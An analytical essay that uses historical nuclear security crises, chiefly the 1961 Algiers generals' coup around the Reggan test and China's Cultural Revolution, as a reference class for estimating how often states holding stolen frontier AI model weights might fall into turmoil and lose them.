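# How often nuclear-armed states fall into acute turmoil, and what that suggests about states holding stolen AI models

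## The question, and what controlling a nuclear weapon involves

Several states have gone through coups, mutinies or mass political violence while they had nuclear weapons, and one, the Soviet Union, broke up. Most of the evidence comes from six cases: France in 1961, China during the Cultural Revolution, the Soviet Union from 1990 to 1992, Russia in 1993 and 2023, Pakistan since 1988, and North Korea, where outsiders have long feared a collapse that has not happened. Security scholars have studied such crises to learn how well governments keep control of their arsenals under political stress.

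The same history bears on a newer forecasting problem. If a state steals a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time, how likely is the state to lose control of its own institutions some years later? If it does, how likely is the stolen model to pass to somebody else?

The state would have stolen the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

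There is no public record of a state collapsing while it held stolen frontier model weights, so a forecaster has to estimate the frequency from other cases. Nuclear-armed states are an obvious choice, because they too keep something secret and dangerous behind guards whose loyalty depends on the state. The comparison is limited, though, because weights are a file and a warhead is a physical object.

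### Reference classes and base rates

Car insurers face this kind of problem when a nineteen-year-old applies for a policy. The company knows nothing about how she drives, so it looks at other nineteen-year-olds. Say 1,000 of them held policies for a year and 90 had an accident. The company starts from a 9 per cent chance of an accident and adjusts it when it learns that she drives a delivery van at night. Those 1,000 drivers are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that a forecast can start from how often things happened in them. The 9 per cent is the base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in the reference class, before any adjustment for the specifics of the new case.

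Insurers also have to count exposure, and the sensible unit is the driver-year, because someone who has driven for ten years has had about ten times as many chances to crash as someone who has driven for one. The equivalent for nuclear weapons is the state-year, which is one state holding nuclear weapons for one year.

A forecast about stolen weights needs estimates of how often a state falls into turmoil, per state-year, and how often turmoil leads to a leak. A leak means that a weapon, material, design or AI model passes out of the control of the state that held it. To use invented figures, if turmoil occurred once every 50 state-years and led to a leak one time in five, the starting estimate would be one leak from turmoil every 250 state-years.

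Both numbers depend heavily on what counts as turmoil. Severe turmoil is an organised armed challenge to a central government or its command of its own forces, factional violence that breaks down its authority, or the state's breakup. Broad turmoil also includes contested successions, purges of top officials and large-scale unrest. A general marching on the capital is severe turmoil, while a year of manoeuvring among a dictator's heirs after his death is only broad turmoil unless it leads to armed fighting. Few cases meet the severe definition. The broad definition adds more, but in many of them nobody came near the weapons.

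### Earlier work on unstable nuclear states

Lewis Dunn, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, discussed this in a 1978 article, "Military Politics, Nuclear Proliferation, and the Nuclear 'Coup d'Etat'". Most of the countries that then looked likely to seek the bomb had a history of successful or attempted military coups. Dunn suggested that in such countries access to nuclear weapons could itself become a prize, giving power and bargaining leverage to whoever got it.

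Leonard Spector's *Going nuclear* (1987), the Carnegie Endowment's third annual survey of the spread of nuclear weapons, includes a chapter on how instability affects nuclear control. Spector thought that weapons could change hands when political control shifted over the territory where they were kept. He also found it plausible that a radical government could come to power and inherit an arsenal, and he expected prevention to be costly and in some cases impossible. He conceded that no radical government had yet inherited nuclear arms, but he said there were already precedents for the main elements of the scenario.

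Both men wrote before the Soviet Union collapsed. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013) had more history to draw on in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*. Henry Sokolski directed the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, and Bruno Tertrais worked at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique in France. They commissioned case studies of France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan, and asked each author how political instability had affected nuclear security and use control.

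Tertrais writes in his introduction that events after 1987 proved Spector right. That is true of weapons and territory, since the Soviet breakup left nuclear weapons in four new states. The claim is overstated for the radical government, because none of the four case studies ends with such a government holding an arsenal.

By Tertrais's rough count, four of nine states that built nuclear weapons, or "nearly 50 percent", had severe political crises that involved the security or control of those weapons. This figure is hard to use because it leaves out Israel, which he elsewhere treats as nuclear-armed, and ignores how long each state has had the weapons. A country with sixty years of exposure counts the same as one with ten, so a count in state-years has to replace this figure.

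Sokolski doubts how much the cases can teach. In his preface he argues that each crisis depended on a unique set of people whose intentions outsiders can rarely determine, and that the technical fixes were specific to their time. That is a good reason not to copy what France did in 1961, but a weaker objection to counting how often such crises happen. Insurers can estimate how often cars will crash even though crashes have many different causes. But insurers have records of thousands of crashes, while there are only a handful of these crises, and governments have hidden much of what happened in them.

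The volume's contributors interpret even the available facts differently. Tertrais on France and Feroz Hassan Khan on Pakistan find that the danger was smaller than many believed, while the chapters on China and the Soviet Union describe alarming episodes that were little known. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who comments on all four cases in Sokolski and Tertrais, traces the split to an older argument between optimists and pessimists. Optimists expect states to recognise how unusual nuclear weapons are, build careful procedures around them, and come through crises with those procedures strained but intact. They also expect closer inspection to show that most near misses were less dangerous than they seemed. Pessimists expect procedures to be only as reliable as the people who carry them out, and improvised fixes to create new hazards.

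Feaver finds some support for both optimists and pessimists in the cases, but the Soviet case gives the pessimists much more. No crisis ended in catastrophe, but he cites a comparison by Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, in which a passenger survives a flight after the wing cracks and the engines fail. The passenger is glad to be alive but thinks no better of the aeroplane. A low number of disasters is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence when there are so few cases, and the near misses are some evidence against it.

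### Custody, use control and the locks on warheads

Custody is physical possession of a weapon, its components or its material. Use control is the codes, devices and chain of command that determine who can fire a weapon. Someone can have one without the other. A thief who steals a locked warhead has custody but not use control, while a defence minister plotting against his president may have use control without custody.

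Stable governments suffer lapses of both kinds, so turmoil adds to a risk that already exists. In August 2007 an American B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one air base to another because personnel mistakenly believed that ground crews had removed the warheads. Around 2000 President Clinton lost the card that authenticated his orders, and officials found out only months later, when the codes were due to be changed.

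The best-known barrier between holding a nuclear weapon and being able to use it is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock built into or attached to a warhead. The weapon will not arm without the right code. Tertrais traces the American programme to 1960, when Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy looked at how the United States guarded its nuclear weapons in Europe against theft and unauthorised use, and found one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

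The earliest locks were mechanical, with three or four digits. Later electronic versions accept codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. Designers also buried the locks inside the warhead, so that trying to wire around them damages the weapon so badly that only the factory can repair it. A PAL keeps a thief from using a stolen warhead as a bomb, but it doesn't prevent the theft or help recover the warhead. The thief still has the plutonium or enriched uranium inside.

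The locks spread slowly. In the early 1980s, about half of the American weapons in Europe still had the old four-digit combinations. Until 1998, Britain kept a free-fall bomb in service that crews armed by turning a bicycle-lock key. According to Tertrais, British submarine commanders could still launch their missiles without any outside input in 2013.

### Always and never

Feaver (1992–93), in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, gives what has become the standard account of why a government would leave such weapons so loosely locked. Reliable information on new nuclear states was scarce at the time, so he reasoned from the pressures that would shape any command system. A nuclear weapon should always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise, but measures that serve one of these aims tend to weaken the other.

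A government that fears a surprise attack wants to scatter its weapons, keep them moving, and authorise some commanders in advance to fire if the attack kills the leadership or cuts its communications. But if it fears thieves or mutineers, it wants the weapons in a few guarded places, with the codes held centrally. Tertrais judges that in practice procedures lean towards "always". In the 1950s, for example, the American air defence command could fire nuclear weapons in combat without the president's specific approval. PALs ease the conflict somewhat, because a government can move locked weapons out of their bunkers in a crisis with less risk that someone will misuse them.

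The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications) defines the terms that grew out of this. Positive control serves "always" and negative control serves "never". An assertive system keeps authority at the top, while a delegative one passes it down to commanders. A state can shift between the two as a crisis unfolds, so control that is tight and central in peacetime may become much looser.

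All of this assumes that there is one proper authority, which is no longer a safe assumption during a coup or a breakup. If two men each claim to be head of state and give an officer contradictory orders, he cannot obey "always" without risking a breach of "never". Locks on the weapons do not help him determine which man represents the government.

### The Cheget

Russian leaders, like Soviet leaders before them, exercise their authority over nuclear weapons through the Cheget, a portable console often called the nuclear briefcase. It entered service in 1983 as part of a launch-control system named Kazbek. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one. Before the post of president existed, the Communist Party's general secretary had the leader's console.

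Accounts differ on what the second and third consoles can do. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, says the president's console has priority. The president can use it to raise the alert level and, once the early-warning system has registered an American launch, to send the codes that unblock Soviet or Russian missiles. The other two are normally used only for conferring and giving advice, but they gain launch powers if the forces are already on heightened alert and the president's console has been out of contact for a long time.

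Tertrais, by contrast, writes that most informed sources believe any one of the three holders can launch, although according to some accounts all three must agree, together with a commander of the strategic forces. Sokov's account is more detailed, but he acknowledges that vital parts of Kazbek remain classified.

The disagreement matters less for the study of coups than it seems, because on either account the military can act without the president once somebody has isolated him. The holders of the other two consoles are authorised insiders, so codes offer little protection against them. Tertrais quotes Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, as saying that no safeguards reliably prevent misbehaviour "at the very apex of government".

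### Five ways to lose control

Sokov divides the loss of control over nuclear weapons into five types, two involving custody and three involving use. Each type has an example from the last two years of the Soviet Union or the months after its collapse, although some examples fit loosely.

Loss of custody:

- A group outside the government captures weapons. In January 1990 members of the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a nationalist movement, reportedly tried to seize tactical nuclear weapons during the violence in Baku.
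- The state breaks up, and it becomes unclear who owns the weapons and whom their guards should obey. Four of the fifteen states that emerged from the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons on their territory.

Loss of control over use:

- The officials entitled to order a launch can no longer get an order through, and their authority may pass into the wrong hands. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from his Cheget.
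- Officers in direct charge of weapons become able to use them without authorisation. During the breakup a joint command of the successor states looked after the arsenal and acquired a degree of autonomy that Sokov places close to this type.
- Unauthorised people penetrate the command system. Officers in control of some missiles and bombers in Ukraine swore allegiance to the new Ukrainian state, a case that Sokov admits fits only "with some stretching".

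These types overlap. The August coup could equally be classed as penetration of the command system, since some of the men who held the consoles had no right to them. Sokov and Feaver also disagree about whether control was lost. Sokov concludes that it held throughout, though barely, and that there is no evidence any weapon went missing. Feaver, drawing on Sokov's chapter, counts the coup as a loss of legitimate political control. Any tally of such crises has to record custody of the weapons separately from control over their use, or it will count the same three days as both a success and a failure.

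Sokov's five types cover finished weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. For bomb material, he distinguishes only between theft by outsiders and theft by people who work with it. Neither scheme covers designs. In another chapter, which draws lessons from the four cases, Gregory Giles warns that the usual focus on weapons and delivery systems can leave design information and production components exposed. A thief can copy a design and leave the original in place, so the loss may stay hidden for years. In this respect, designs are the part of a nuclear programme most like model weights.

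## France, April 1961: a generals' coup around a nuclear test

In April 1961 French engineers were preparing a nuclear test near Reggan, a small town in the Algerian Sahara, when four generals seized power in Algiers. Paris ordered the test brought forward, and the rebels asked the general in charge of the test to save the device for them. He detonated it on the fourth morning of the coup.

Algeria was then French territory, and about 480,000 French soldiers were there to put down a rebellion for independence. Army officers had helped Charles de Gaulle return to power in 1958, believing he would keep Algeria French. By 11 April 1961 he was talking publicly about a sovereign Algerian state. Generals Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller conspired to stop him. Challe took the lead. He had commanded the French forces in Algeria until de Gaulle replaced him in 1960.

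The fullest account of what happened at Reggan is Bruno Tertrais's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais. He used two French histories of the coup, memoirs and testimony from people who were at the site, and information from France's atomic energy commission, the CEA. The test, codenamed Gerboise verte (green jerboa), was of a plutonium bomb design called R1. An order of 30 March allowed the team to fire the device on or after 24 April, but the date then slipped to 1 May because the engineers needed more time.

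### Two sets of orders

The revolt began on the night of 21–22 April. By Saturday morning the generals held Algiers and could count on about 25,000 soldiers. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1961) for that day reported that they claimed to control all of Algeria and the Sahara.

People in Paris feared an attack on the capital. *When Armies Divide* (2013), by Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, quotes Constantin Melnik, the prime minister's intelligence coordinator. Melnik remembered rusting tanks without ammunition outside government buildings and a plane ready to take de Gaulle to London.

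De Gaulle met his prime minister at nine that Saturday morning, and at 11.30 the authorities at Reggan conferred with Paris. Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle decided to bring the test forward during the meeting or just after it. According to a CEA document, the formal order came on Sunday and called for a detonation on or after 24 April.

General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test group, also heard from Challe, a fellow air force general he knew well. The rebels may have learned that the test was close from a notice Thiry had issued to warn aircraft. According to Yves Rocard, a founder of the French bomb programme, Challe told Thiry not to set off his little bomb but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry replied, "Yes, yes, we'll see."

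Witnesses disagree about what he meant. Some say Thiry sided with the rebels at first and changed his mind a day later, while others say he was only stalling Challe. The pressure on him grew on Sunday afternoon, when people at the base learned that General Gustave Mentré, who commanded the French forces in the Sahara, had joined the revolt. Mentré's headquarters told every unit in the region to obey Challe. The base's staff received news bulletins with statements from both Algiers and Paris.

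The loyalty of the troops at Reggan was also in doubt. The army had sent 424 soldiers there for an exercise in fighting under nuclear conditions, and some of the units at the base openly sympathised with the revolt. Colonel Celerier, who commanded the base, kept the armoured units out in the desert sun for long periods and told them it was part of the exercise. On Sunday night the armoured units cheered a rumour of a coup in Paris, and on Monday Celerier still feared that they would act.

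Jean Viard, who directed the technical team, urged Thiry to detonate the device. He thought the generals in Algiers might use it to bargain with Paris. He also worried about the desert heat, which was rising every day and making the measuring instruments unreliable. The tests had to take place at dawn, so each missed morning meant a full day's delay. But the forecast for Monday's winds was bad. Pierre Billaud, the CEA engineer in charge of the device, suspected that Thiry used the forecast as an excuse to wait and see who was winning.

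### The small car and the explosion

By Monday 24 April, Thiry had set the test for dawn on Tuesday. The device's nuclear core had to travel about 50 kilometres from the base to the firing tower. Viard sent out a heavily guarded but empty convoy, while an engineer named Pierre Thierry drove the core to the tower in a Citroën 2CV, a cheap and common French car.

Accounts differ on whose car it was and why Viard chose it. In one version, he chose it because its soft suspension suited a delicate load on a rough track. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire Algeria, April 1961* (2022) traces how the story grew into a legend in which the car carried a complete bomb from the port of Algiers.

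At three on Tuesday morning the base cut its communications with Algiers, so that Paris would be the first to announce the test. Sand was blowing across the site by then. Thiry could still have called off the test, and Billaud later said that in normal circumstances he should have. The device went off at 6.05.

Gerboise verte yielded between 0.7 and 1.2 kilotons, according to a classified French report that leaked in 2010. The expected yield was 6 to 18 kilotons, and France's first test had yielded 70.

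The fault was in the timing of the neutrons. In such a device, conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, and a burst of neutrons must start the chain reaction when the plutonium is close to its densest. If the burst comes too soon, the plutonium blows itself apart before much of it has split. Billaud said the heat and sand winds made the neutrons arrive five microseconds early. Jean-Damien Pô, a French analyst, writes that the team had not finished preparing this part of the device when the order came from Paris. Tertrais considers the two explanations compatible, and both suggest that the test was rushed. The same design worked in 1963.

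### When the coup ended

Tertrais writes that the four generals gave up at about two o'clock that same morning, before the device went off. That appears to be a day too early. The Swiss consul general in Algiers, whose report is in the Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007), spent the afternoon of 25 April discussing with other diplomats how to deal with the rebel leaders. That evening he watched from his hotel balcony as the gendarmes retook the city. The Foreign Legion's paratroopers abandoned the main government building in the first hours of 26 April.

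Other accounts agree with him. The Global Nonviolent Action Database dates the generals' flight to the night of 25 April. According to a press report from Algiers dated 27 April (*Escape from Algiers*, National Library of New Zealand), Salan, Zeller and Jouhaud drove away early on 26 April. *Le putsch d'Alger* (Vaïsse, 2021) counts four days and five nights for the coup, which also places its end in the early hours of the 26th.

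Thiry fired while the rebels still held Algiers and Mentré's headquarters was still telling troops to support them. If he had put the test off by one more day because of the sand, the coup would have been over before the next dawn. If Paris had kept the test on 1 May, still the planned date when the coup began, the device would have been at Reggan throughout the revolt, with only the divided garrison to protect it. Thiry could not have known on Monday how soon the rebels would give up, but de Gaulle guessed well when he told an adviser at the start that it would all take three days.

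### Why Paris hurried

Donald Brennan, an American strategist, brought the episode to security specialists' attention in a short 1968 article. He relied on one unnamed senior official in the French nuclear establishment. In Brennan's account, France fired the device to keep it from the rebels, and the engineers adjusted it to make sure it would explode, even if that meant a lower yield. Leonard Spector's *Going nuclear* later added the possibility that the rebels had taken control of the base itself.

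Jenkins repeated the story for years, then asked former French intelligence officials about it. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (2008), he wrote that it had "never happened".

Tertrais rejects both versions. He writes that the rebels never controlled the base, and he found no evidence that anyone had adjusted the device. But Challe did ask for the device, and the coup did change the date of the test. Tertrais thinks de Gaulle wanted to show the army, the French public and the rest of the world that he was still in charge, while Thiry and the others at Reggan acted partly out of fear that somebody would seize the device.

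Tertrais bases his account of de Gaulle's motive mainly on what three men who worked closely with the president told the journalist Pierre Abramovici in the 1990s. The defence minister, Pierre Messmer, said that de Gaulle wanted to teach the rebels a lesson. One of Messmer's assistants said the purpose was to "show who the boss was", and an assistant to de Gaulle remembered it as a message to Algiers. All three were loyal men recalling events from thirty years earlier, and they had a reason to prefer a story in which the president was confident rather than frightened. Messmer is an especially weak witness because he told a seminar in 1992 that he himself had ordered the team to keep to the planned date, without asking de Gaulle, and that he knew of no rebel pressure to stop the test.

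Tertrais also argues that de Gaulle would have had the device destroyed at once if he had feared its capture, and that Thiry could have fired it at any hour, instead of waiting for dawn, if he had only wanted to get rid of it. The army even went ahead with its exercise. According to Jadaliyya, the French military knowingly exposed close to 200 men to radiation in the exercise, with some waiting in trenches near the blast and others driving tanks towards its centre afterwards.

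This argument has a gap. The engineers had asked for time until 1 May, so they may have been unable to fire the device on the Saturday even if de Gaulle had wanted them to. They could still have sabotaged it, but nobody seems to have ordered that.

The evidence about fear at Reggan is better because it comes from several people who were there. Viard worried about a bargaining chip, and Jean Bellec, an officer at the base, remembered people expecting the rebels to use the device for blackmail, at least in the press. Rocard wrote that the purpose of the test was to "clean the site of any atomic bomb". He may have been describing Thiry's motive or de Gaulle's, and de Gaulle quite possibly had both reasons in mind.

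By 2013 Jenkins had changed his mind again. In *When Armies Divide* he calls 1961 the "one real-life case" of an army dividing around a nuclear weapon and quotes Challe's call to Thiry, but he adds that the rebels never followed up on the call or tried to seize the device. *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (Orr, 2013), RAND's notice of his book, also titled *When Armies Divide*, says that the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device". That is close to Tertrais's position, though Tertrais thinks the danger was smaller.

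Foreign governments seem to have missed the episode. Tertrais found no sign in American records that Washington knew at the time what was happening at Reggan. Similar episodes in more secretive countries could easily have stayed hidden, so any count of them is probably too low.

### What the rebels could have done with it

Even if the generals had seized the device, they would have had great difficulty using it as a weapon. France had built R1 to explode on top of a tower, not to be moved in one piece or set off on command somewhere else. The engineers stored the nuclear core and the conventional explosives 200 to 300 metres apart. An automated mechanism in the tower put the parts together, and the military held the key that started it. To use R1 anywhere else, the rebels would have had to build a new assembly mechanism and a new way to detonate it remotely. They could perhaps have carried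 out the test themselves at a moment of their choosing, but only with the help of CEA staff who wanted no part of the revolt.

The rebels could have gained custody of the bomb without much control over its use. They would still have had the plutonium and the publicity. Tertrais imagines the Paris newspapers announcing that the rebels had the bomb.

Taking the device would not have been easy either. Reggan is about 1,000 miles south of the coast. The site's guard was light, apparently a company of soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes, but Tertrais estimates that an assault would have needed a regiment of 1,000 to 1,500 men brought in by air. The generals had six reliable regiments and needed all of them to hold the coastal cities. It made more sense to win the coup first, which would have given them control of the device anyway.

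The plotters do not seem to have thought very hard about the device. Salan and Jouhaud both opposed France's nuclear programme, which they saw as a distraction from the war in Algeria. If the plotters had cared about the device, they would surely have held Billaud, the engineer in charge of it, when they had the chance. He was flying to Reggan with one colleague when their aircraft was ordered to land in Algiers, where a rebel unit checked the two men's papers and let them continue.

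### Who commanded at Reggan

The base and the test group had different chains of command. Celerier's base answered to a special weapons command in Paris for its nuclear work, but to the Sahara command, under Mentré, for defence and public order. Once Mentré joined the revolt, rebel orders reached Celerier through his normal chain of command. He could have obeyed them and claimed afterwards that he had only followed the rules.

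Thiry's test group answered to the defence ministry and the CEA, and had its own communications link to the special weapons command in Paris, which Thiry also headed. Algiers supplied both organisations but commanded neither directly. This arrangement therefore worsened the conflict over orders at the base, but let Paris reach the test group without going through anyone in Algeria. Tertrais counts such complicated command arrangements as a hazard in a crisis, though at Reggan the arrangement also helped save the situation.

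Even with the link to Paris, much depended on Thiry. He could postpone the test on his own authority, and the weather gave him a respectable reason to do so. Several things encouraged him to side with Paris, including Viard's urging and two interventions from de Gaulle's office to hurry the test. The nuclear staff also had a professional reason to be loyal, since their work depended on de Gaulle's programme.

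The army had decided in January 1961 to move the Sahara command from Algiers to Reggan, but had not yet done so when the coup began. If the move had happened on time, Mentré would have been in the same town as the device when he joined the revolt.

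## China, 1966–1971: the Cultural Revolution and the weapons program

On 27 October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. The medium-range DF-2 flew from Gansu province over populated areas, and its 12-kiloton warhead exploded above the desert in Xinjiang, about 500 miles away.

China was then five months into the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong, chairman of the Communist Party, had launched in May 1966 as a struggle against "revisionists". He used it to silence critics who blamed him for failed economic policies. Groups of young radicals called Red Guards attacked officials across the country. The formal campaign ended in 1969, but purges continued until 1971. China had tested its first atomic bomb only in October 1964, so its warhead stockpile and missile force were new when the upheaval reached them.

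### Who ordered the missile test

Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China in Sokolski and Tertrais, links the test to the radicals' calls to speed up the weapons programme, which he says inspired the Second Artillery Corps, as the missile force was then called. He adds that the launch looked unauthorised to some people. If it was, soldiers had fired a nuclear weapon on their own initiative, and they might have fired the next one at a neighbouring country. In 2014 an American journalist went further, writing that Red Guards had launched the missile themselves.

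Gregory Kulacki, who worked on China for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, rebutted this claim in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (2015), relying on published Chinese histories of the programme. According to these, the technical institutes reported early in 1966 that the test was feasible, and a meeting chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai approved it on 11 March. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, supervised the launch. Kulacki puts the March meeting five months before the Cultural Revolution began. If the campaign began in May, as Stokes has it, the decision still came about two months earlier.

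Kulacki also examined the only source Stokes cites, an extract from Nie's memoirs that *Beijing Review* printed in 1985. Kulacki says Nie describes a careful process that ended with Mao and Zhou's approval. Nie's line about consequences "too ghastly to contemplate", which Stokes quotes, concerns the chance of an accident.

The leaders knew they were taking that risk. Zhou said at the end of the March meeting that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people. But China urgently needed a nuclear missile because its bombers were so backward that American or Soviet fighters could easily have intercepted them. It also could not test one over the open Pacific, as the United States did.

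Kulacki relies on state-authorised histories, a weakness he admits. The archives behind them are closed even to trusted researchers in China's weapons laboratories, and the official historians had good reason to show the Party's leaders in command. Our China Story's *27 October 1966*, a popular history, gives the same date for the decision, but it probably draws on the same official accounts.

A book excerpt published by ThePrint, an Indian news site, offers better support. It says that soon after the first atomic test, Zhou told two senior officials that the leadership had decided to test an air-dropped bomb in 1965, a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. China carried out all three tests in the planned years, so the timing of the 1966 missile test can be explained without reference to radicals.

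A rogue launch would also have been difficult in practice. According to Stokes's own chapter, the Second Artillery did not control warheads in peacetime, because a separate organisation kept them in Qinghai province. Mutinous missile troops would have needed that organisation to send them one. The leadership almost certainly ordered the test.

The launch did make good propaganda. Time magazine reported in 1966 that a special edition of the *People's Daily* was on the streets within an hour of the announcement, and suggested that the Cultural Revolution "needed a bang". Mao may well have welcomed the timing, but that does not show that radicals forced the launch.

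The more serious danger that month was on the railway. Red Guards were commandeering trains all over China, and Kulacki writes that the managers in Qinghai telephoned Zhou to beg him to keep the Red Guards off the train that would carry the warhead to the test. The managers were worried about delay, but a crowd that took the train would also have had custody of a nuclear warhead, possibly without knowing it. Nie got Zhou to issue an order banning wall posters, public denunciations and mass protests inside the nuclear complex.

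### Threats to the weapons plant and the test site

The warheads came from the 221 Factory, near Haiyan in Qinghai. In September 1966 its engineers split into rival factions, one of which supported the more radical side of the Cultural Revolution. The Second Artillery also had power struggles in 1966 and 1967.

Work on the bombs continued, with some delay. The Harvard physicist Hui Zhang drew on Chinese memoirs and other published accounts for *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (2024). Zhang found that design work on the first two-stage hydrogen device fell behind schedule as the campaign spread, though the team still tested it on 28 December 1966. The following month a senior scientist guessed that France would test a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and the designers brought their own full-scale test forward from October to July. The theorists had been quarrelling, but they could agree on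 trying to test before France did.

Meanwhile, in January 1967, a radical group from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, set out to occupy nuclear facilities by force. Nie had the group intercepted before it arrived. Had it reached the gate, the guards could reasonably have wondered whether Mao's nephew was acting for Mao.

Wang Enmao, who commanded the Xinjiang Military Region, warned that he would seize the region's nuclear test site at Lop Nur unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Stokes dates the warning to February 1967. Tertrais, in his introduction to the same volume, puts it around December 1966 and describes it as indirect.

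The date matters because Wang could have seized a nuclear device at Lop Nur in late December, but in February he would probably have found only a test range, its equipment and its staff. Engineers moved the hydrogen device to its test tower around 26 December and exploded it two days later, and the next test was not until June. In either case, Wang was using the site to bargain with Mao over the Red Guards, the kind of leverage that Lewis Dunn described eleven years later.

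The worst violence was in Xining, the capital of Qinghai. Radicals from the 221 Factory joined Red Guards who had occupied the building of the *Qinghai Daily*, the main provincial newspaper. On 23 February 1967 Beijing authorised the army to take control of newspapers and radio stations, and ordered the provincial military commander to retake the building. His deputy, Zhao Yongfu, retook it with gunfire. Stokes, citing a history of the Cultural Revolution by Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals, reports that 169 civilians were killed and 178 injured. The crackdown spread through the city the next day.

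On 5 March, at Nie's urging, Zhou authorised martial law in Qinghai and put the army in charge of the 221 Factory. Major General Jia Qianrui headed the five-man committee that ran the operation. Three months later the province was calm enough for the hydrogen bomb test to go ahead, and on 17 June a bomber dropped a 3.3-megaton bomb over Lop Nur.

The finished warheads were stored near this turmoil, in a ridge about 12 nautical miles from the plant, according to a 1971 American intelligence estimate. One army unit guarded the plant and another looked after the store. Stokes describes no attempt to break into the storage tunnels and reports no missing warhead. The lack of reported incidents may be due partly to luck and partly to secrecy, since he had little Chinese material on the subject.

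The plant also held a weapon for at least part of 1967. According to Zhang, it built two hydrogen bombs for the June test and kept one in storage as a spare. Red Guards and army units kept fighting in parts of the country through that summer.

Military control protected the plant better than the staff. In *The Bomb is Back*, an essay on three books about China's nuclear programme, Zhao (2026) reports that between 1969 and 1971 the authorities persecuted about 80 per cent of the managers at the Qinghai base and about 90 per cent of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. The persecution killed the director, Wu Jilin, and many of the programme's most capable experts. Investigators detained others and accused them of belonging to secret assassination and sabotage groups that did not exist.

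These people knew how to build the weapons. They had strong reasons to flee, and their knowledge would have been valuable to other governments. Zhao does not describe any of them taking designs abroad. But the base was remote and closely guarded, which would have made escape difficult, and many of its staff were devoted to the programme, so the case is a poor guide to what scientists would do in a country that is easier to leave.

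### The failed test of December 1967

Tertrais's introduction describes another episode, which sounds similar to the one at Reggan. He writes that observers saw a test in December 1967 as a "fizzle", meaning that it yielded far less than intended, and that a hasty detonation was to blame.

The December test is weak evidence that the turmoil affected the weapons. Tertrais gives the test a single sentence and doesn't say who was in a hurry or why. Stokes's chapter on China doesn't mention it. The designers also had other reasons to hurry. They had brought the June test forward by three months to beat France, and that bomb worked. A new design can also fail without any political pressure.

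### 22 Base and the move to the mountains

An organisation called 22 Base kept the warheads. Its origins go back to 1958, when Mao had an infantry school in Henan province survey possible sites for testing and storing nuclear weapons. The school's commandant was Jia Qianrui, the general who took over the 221 Factory in 1967. The first storage tunnel in Qinghai was ready in 1964. From then until 1979, 22 Base answered to the commission in charge of defence science, and neither the missile force nor the air force had any say over the stockpile in peacetime.

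Stokes argues that the Cultural Revolution shaped this system, and he is probably right that the turmoil made Chinese leaders more attached to it. Zhou and Nie relied on keeping 22 Base apart from the rest of the army, and they chose its staff for political loyalty. But by his own account the separation dates from 1964, two years before the upheaval began. Having it already in place may be a large part of why no faction got a warhead.

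Soon after the Xining shootings, leaders in Beijing ordered preparations to move warhead production and storage deeper into the interior. By 1969 Jia had begun moving the central store to Taibai County, in the Qinling mountains of Shaanxi province. Stokes says there is too little information to be sure of the reason, and he offers several:

- Taibai had been a candidate since the 1958 survey. It had granite mountains and, from 1961, a railway nearby.
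- The Qinghai store was close to the plant where the unrest had started, and leaders may have feared that warheads would fall into the wrong hands.
- Relations with the Soviet Union were so bad by 1969 that a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites seemed possible, and Taibai was farther from the border.
- The arsenal was growing and may have needed more room.

The order came just after the shootings and about two years before the worst of the Soviet crisis, which suggests that the unrest prompted it. The Soviet explanation remains possible, because the Chinese history Kulacki quotes describes Soviet troops moving into Mongolia as early as 1963. The most likely explanation is that Taibai was already on the list and the violence in Qinghai made the move urgent.

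In 1979 the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, placed 22 Base under the Second Artillery, where it stayed separate from the units that fire the missiles. As Stokes described the system in 2013, Taibai held most of the warheads and each of the six missile bases had only a small number. Crews joined warheads to missiles only when the alert level rose, or occasionally for training.

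Storing warheads centrally, away from the missiles, puts preventing unauthorised use ("never") ahead of keeping the weapons ready for use when ordered ("always"). But a single central store is an attractive target for an enemy's first strike. Warheads must also travel by rail and road between Taibai and the missile bases, and they are easiest to steal in transit. China once feared for a single warhead train, and it now depends on its railways to keep its arsenal usable. Separating warheads from missiles also left the missile force short of expertise. In 1991 its analysts complained that few of its engineers had hands-on experience of inspecting warheads.

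The balance may now be changing. Zhao writes that China's military has been moving towards launch under attack, which means firing after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. To do that, crews need warheads at hand, not stored inside a mountain in another province.

### Lin Biao's alert

In 1969 a different kind of danger arose within China's leadership. On 18 October Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor since April, ordered the armed forces to a higher state of readiness, apparently without asking Mao. He said they had to prepare for a possible Soviet attack. Stokes writes that the order infuriated Mao, who had been relying on the army to keep him in power, and that it seemed tantamount to a coup.

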